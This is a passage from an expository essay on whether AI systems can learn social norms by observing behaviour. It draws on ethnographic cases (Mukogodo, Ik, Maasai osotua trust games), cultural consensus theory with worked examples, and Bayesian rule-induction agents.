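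A reward learned from recordings of Mukogodo childcare would favour daughters. It would predict how parents behave but be a bad guide to what they consider proper. A preference for sons is less definite than a rule such as "share your food", but the same problem would arise for any rule that people sincerely endorse and often break. For example, IRL would learn a reward that favours bribery from behaviour in a country Bicchieri imagines, where bribes are common even though many people condemn them and the law forbids them.

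People can also avoid situations where a norm would apply. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he lived among them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. Other researchers have disputed Turnbull's portrait, but the behaviour he describes illustrates the difficulty. Recordings of it would contain very few returned favours, so a program would learn that reciprocity is worth nothing to the Ik, even though their efforts to avoid debts make sense only if they felt bound to repay them.

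### "This is an osotua game"

The same people can also follow different norms in situations that look identical. Maasai use the word *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", for a lasting relationship in which partners give each other what they need. The ten men Cronk interviewed agreed closely on how it works. A partner asks only for what he needs, and the other gives that much if he can, but no more. The gifts are not loans, and one partner may do all the giving for years.

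Cronk then had 100 Maasai men play 50 trust games. Each player began with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second, and Cronk tripled that amount. The second player could then return as much as he liked. In half the games, the instructions included one extra sentence: "This is an osotua game."

With that sentence, first players gave an average of 31 per cent of their money, instead of 38 per cent without it. They expected 64 shillings back instead of 90. Second players returned 26 per cent of what they had, instead of 33 per cent. The logic of the game also seems to have changed. In the ordinary games, men who gave more expected a larger share in return, as an investor would. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share to men who had given less. Cronk argues that the smaller gifts do not mean less trust, because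 an osotua partner should give only what the other needs.

The evidence is modest, because there were only 25 games of each kind and the difference in what first players gave could by itself be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for a pooled reward. The coins on the table and the possible moves were the same in both versions, so a program that recorded only those would treat all 50 as the same game. It would learn that first players give about 34 per cent, which is an average across two versions in which players understood the purpose of the gift differently.

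A designer could add a feature for the extra sentence, but only after learning about osotua and that it matters here. The men who played the ordinary game knew about osotua but apparently didn't apply it when no one mentioned it. Cronk recommends combining such games with ethnographic research to learn which local ideas might apply. Oliveira and colleagues' agents learned from one kitchen with one set of instructions, so their data could not show whether describing the game differently would have changed how much people shared.

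### When common conduct is good evidence

Despite these failures, what people usually do is evidence of their norms, because norms shape behaviour. Children absorb many of their values by watching, as Meltzoff said, and adults who move abroad pick up local norms in the same way. If everyone on a train platform stands in line, a visitor can safely conclude that pushing in is wrong.

Cronk suggests that behaviour is more likely to match a culture's prescriptions when those prescriptions help people coordinate. Osotua works only if both partners act on it, whereas Mukogodo parents can favour daughters without anyone else adjusting. If he is right, a learned reward should be a better guide to how people in a community queue or exchange gifts than to what they believe about raising children. Cronk presents this as a hypothesis, and two examples from one people are too few to settle it.

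Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching. Bicchieri mentions the rule against staring at people you pass in the street. A newcomer sees nobody staring and nobody walking backwards, but can't tell from behaviour alone which would give offence. Bicchieri says people can learn many such rules only by trial and error.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have a way to test whether a group has a common answer before they report one. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, started from the problem that informants disagree and the researcher has no answer key. Their theory makes three assumptions:

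- Each question has one correct answer for the whole group, in the sense of what the culture holds to be true.
- People answer independently of one another.
- Each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability that they know the answer to any given question. Otherwise they guess.

On true-or-false questions, two people i and j then give the same answer with probability

P(match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / 2

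Doubling the match rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives D_i D_j. With three or more people, we have enough pairs to work out everyone's competence without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose Ana's answers match Ben's on 63.5 per cent of the questions and Carla's on 63.5 per cent, while Ben's and Carla's match on 54.5 per cent. The corrected figures are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09. The square of Ana's competence is 0.27 × 0.27 / 0.09, or 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben and Carla each have a competence of 0.3. If Ana answers "true" to a question and the other two answer "false", the correct answer has an 85 per cent probability of being "true", although a majority vote would give "false".

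A researcher can calculate a majority or an average from any set of answers, even meaningless ones. Romney and colleagues therefore check whether one pattern explains nearly all the agreement between people. They put the corrected match rates in a table with a row and a column for each person and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each pattern explains. If the group shares one answer key, the largest eigenvalue should be several times the next one, and everyone's estimated competence should be positive.

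Four people with a competence of 0.8 and the same answer key would ideally give eigenvalues of 2.56, 0, 0 and 0. If they were instead two pairs with unrelated answer keys, the eigenvalues would be 1.28, 1.28, 0 and 0. The researcher could still count the votes on each question, but the totals would not represent either pair's beliefs.

The check gave opposite results for two sets of beliefs in the same Guatemalan town. Weller had asked people there to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the main pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the next for 8 per cent. For hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the main pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants shared beliefs about contagion but had no coherent shared beliefs about hot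 and cold medicine.

All but one of the 24 informants in the contagion task called mumps contagious, while 13 of 23 said that it did not need cold medicine. A pooled model would output the majority view in each case, but only the first could be called a belief that people in the town hold as a group.

Romney and colleagues also tried the method on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. Competence estimated from the students' agreement correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on the claim that someone called Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which most of the students believed. The method can therefore return a mistake that most of the group shares. If a researcher asked Saudi men what other men think of women working outside the home, they might largely agree and still be wrong.

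The theory applies to shared beliefs, and Romney and colleagues say that preferences need a different kind of model, so a designer can't run the check on sharing rates or fitted rewards. But the designer could ask group members true-or-false questions about the rule, such as whether a cook with plenty of onions ought to help one who asks. If the answers passed the check, the designer could say that the group has a view on the rule. Separate questions about what people do and what they think others expect would test the rest of Bicchieri's conditions.

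### Learning rules instead of one reward

Some researchers have built agents that try to infer norms directly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, separate the rules a group shares from what each member wants. Their agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent maximizes

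own reward − expected cost of breaking the rules

where the expected cost depends on how probable the agent thinks each rule is. A rule can be a prohibition, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, or an obligation, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

The agents learn the rules by watching for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. In an invented example, a hungry agent that passes an apple in a neighbour's territory takes it 80 per cent of the time if there is no rule against it and 10 per cent if there is. An observer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rule exists. After three hungry agents leave the apple alone, the probability is 83 per cent. If a fourth takes it, the probability drops to 37 per cent. An agent that isn't hungry would leave the apple whether or not there was a rule, so the observer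 learns nothing about the rule from watching it. For the same reason, queueing for a crowded train is better evidence of a norm than brushing one's teeth.

Learning a group's rules separately from its desires lets an AI system obey the ban on taking a neighbour's apples while pursuing its own user's goals. A pooled reward would mix that ban with the group's average appetite for apples. In the simulations, the rules also persisted as newcomers replaced experienced agents that died.

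Other programs learn norms from sanctions, changing their habits when other agents punish them. Punishment is more direct evidence of disapproval than ordinary behaviour. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than such programs. Sanctions are also rare when nearly everyone obeys a norm, and Bicchieri notes that people may not enforce some norms at all. In Riyadh, a husband who kept his wife at home for fear of gossip would never find out whether anyone would have gossiped.

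Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make learning manageable by having their agents assume that everyone else already knows the rules. They acknowledge that this may be inaccurate, since the others may be uncertain too. An agent that made this assumption about the Saudi families would become more confident of a rule against wives working outside the home each time it saw a family give up a second salary. If it then complied, its behaviour would be further evidence of the rule for anyone watching. Observing more families would not correct the error, because many of the husbands had misjudged one another in the same way. Bursztyn and colleagues found the error by asking the men what they thought.
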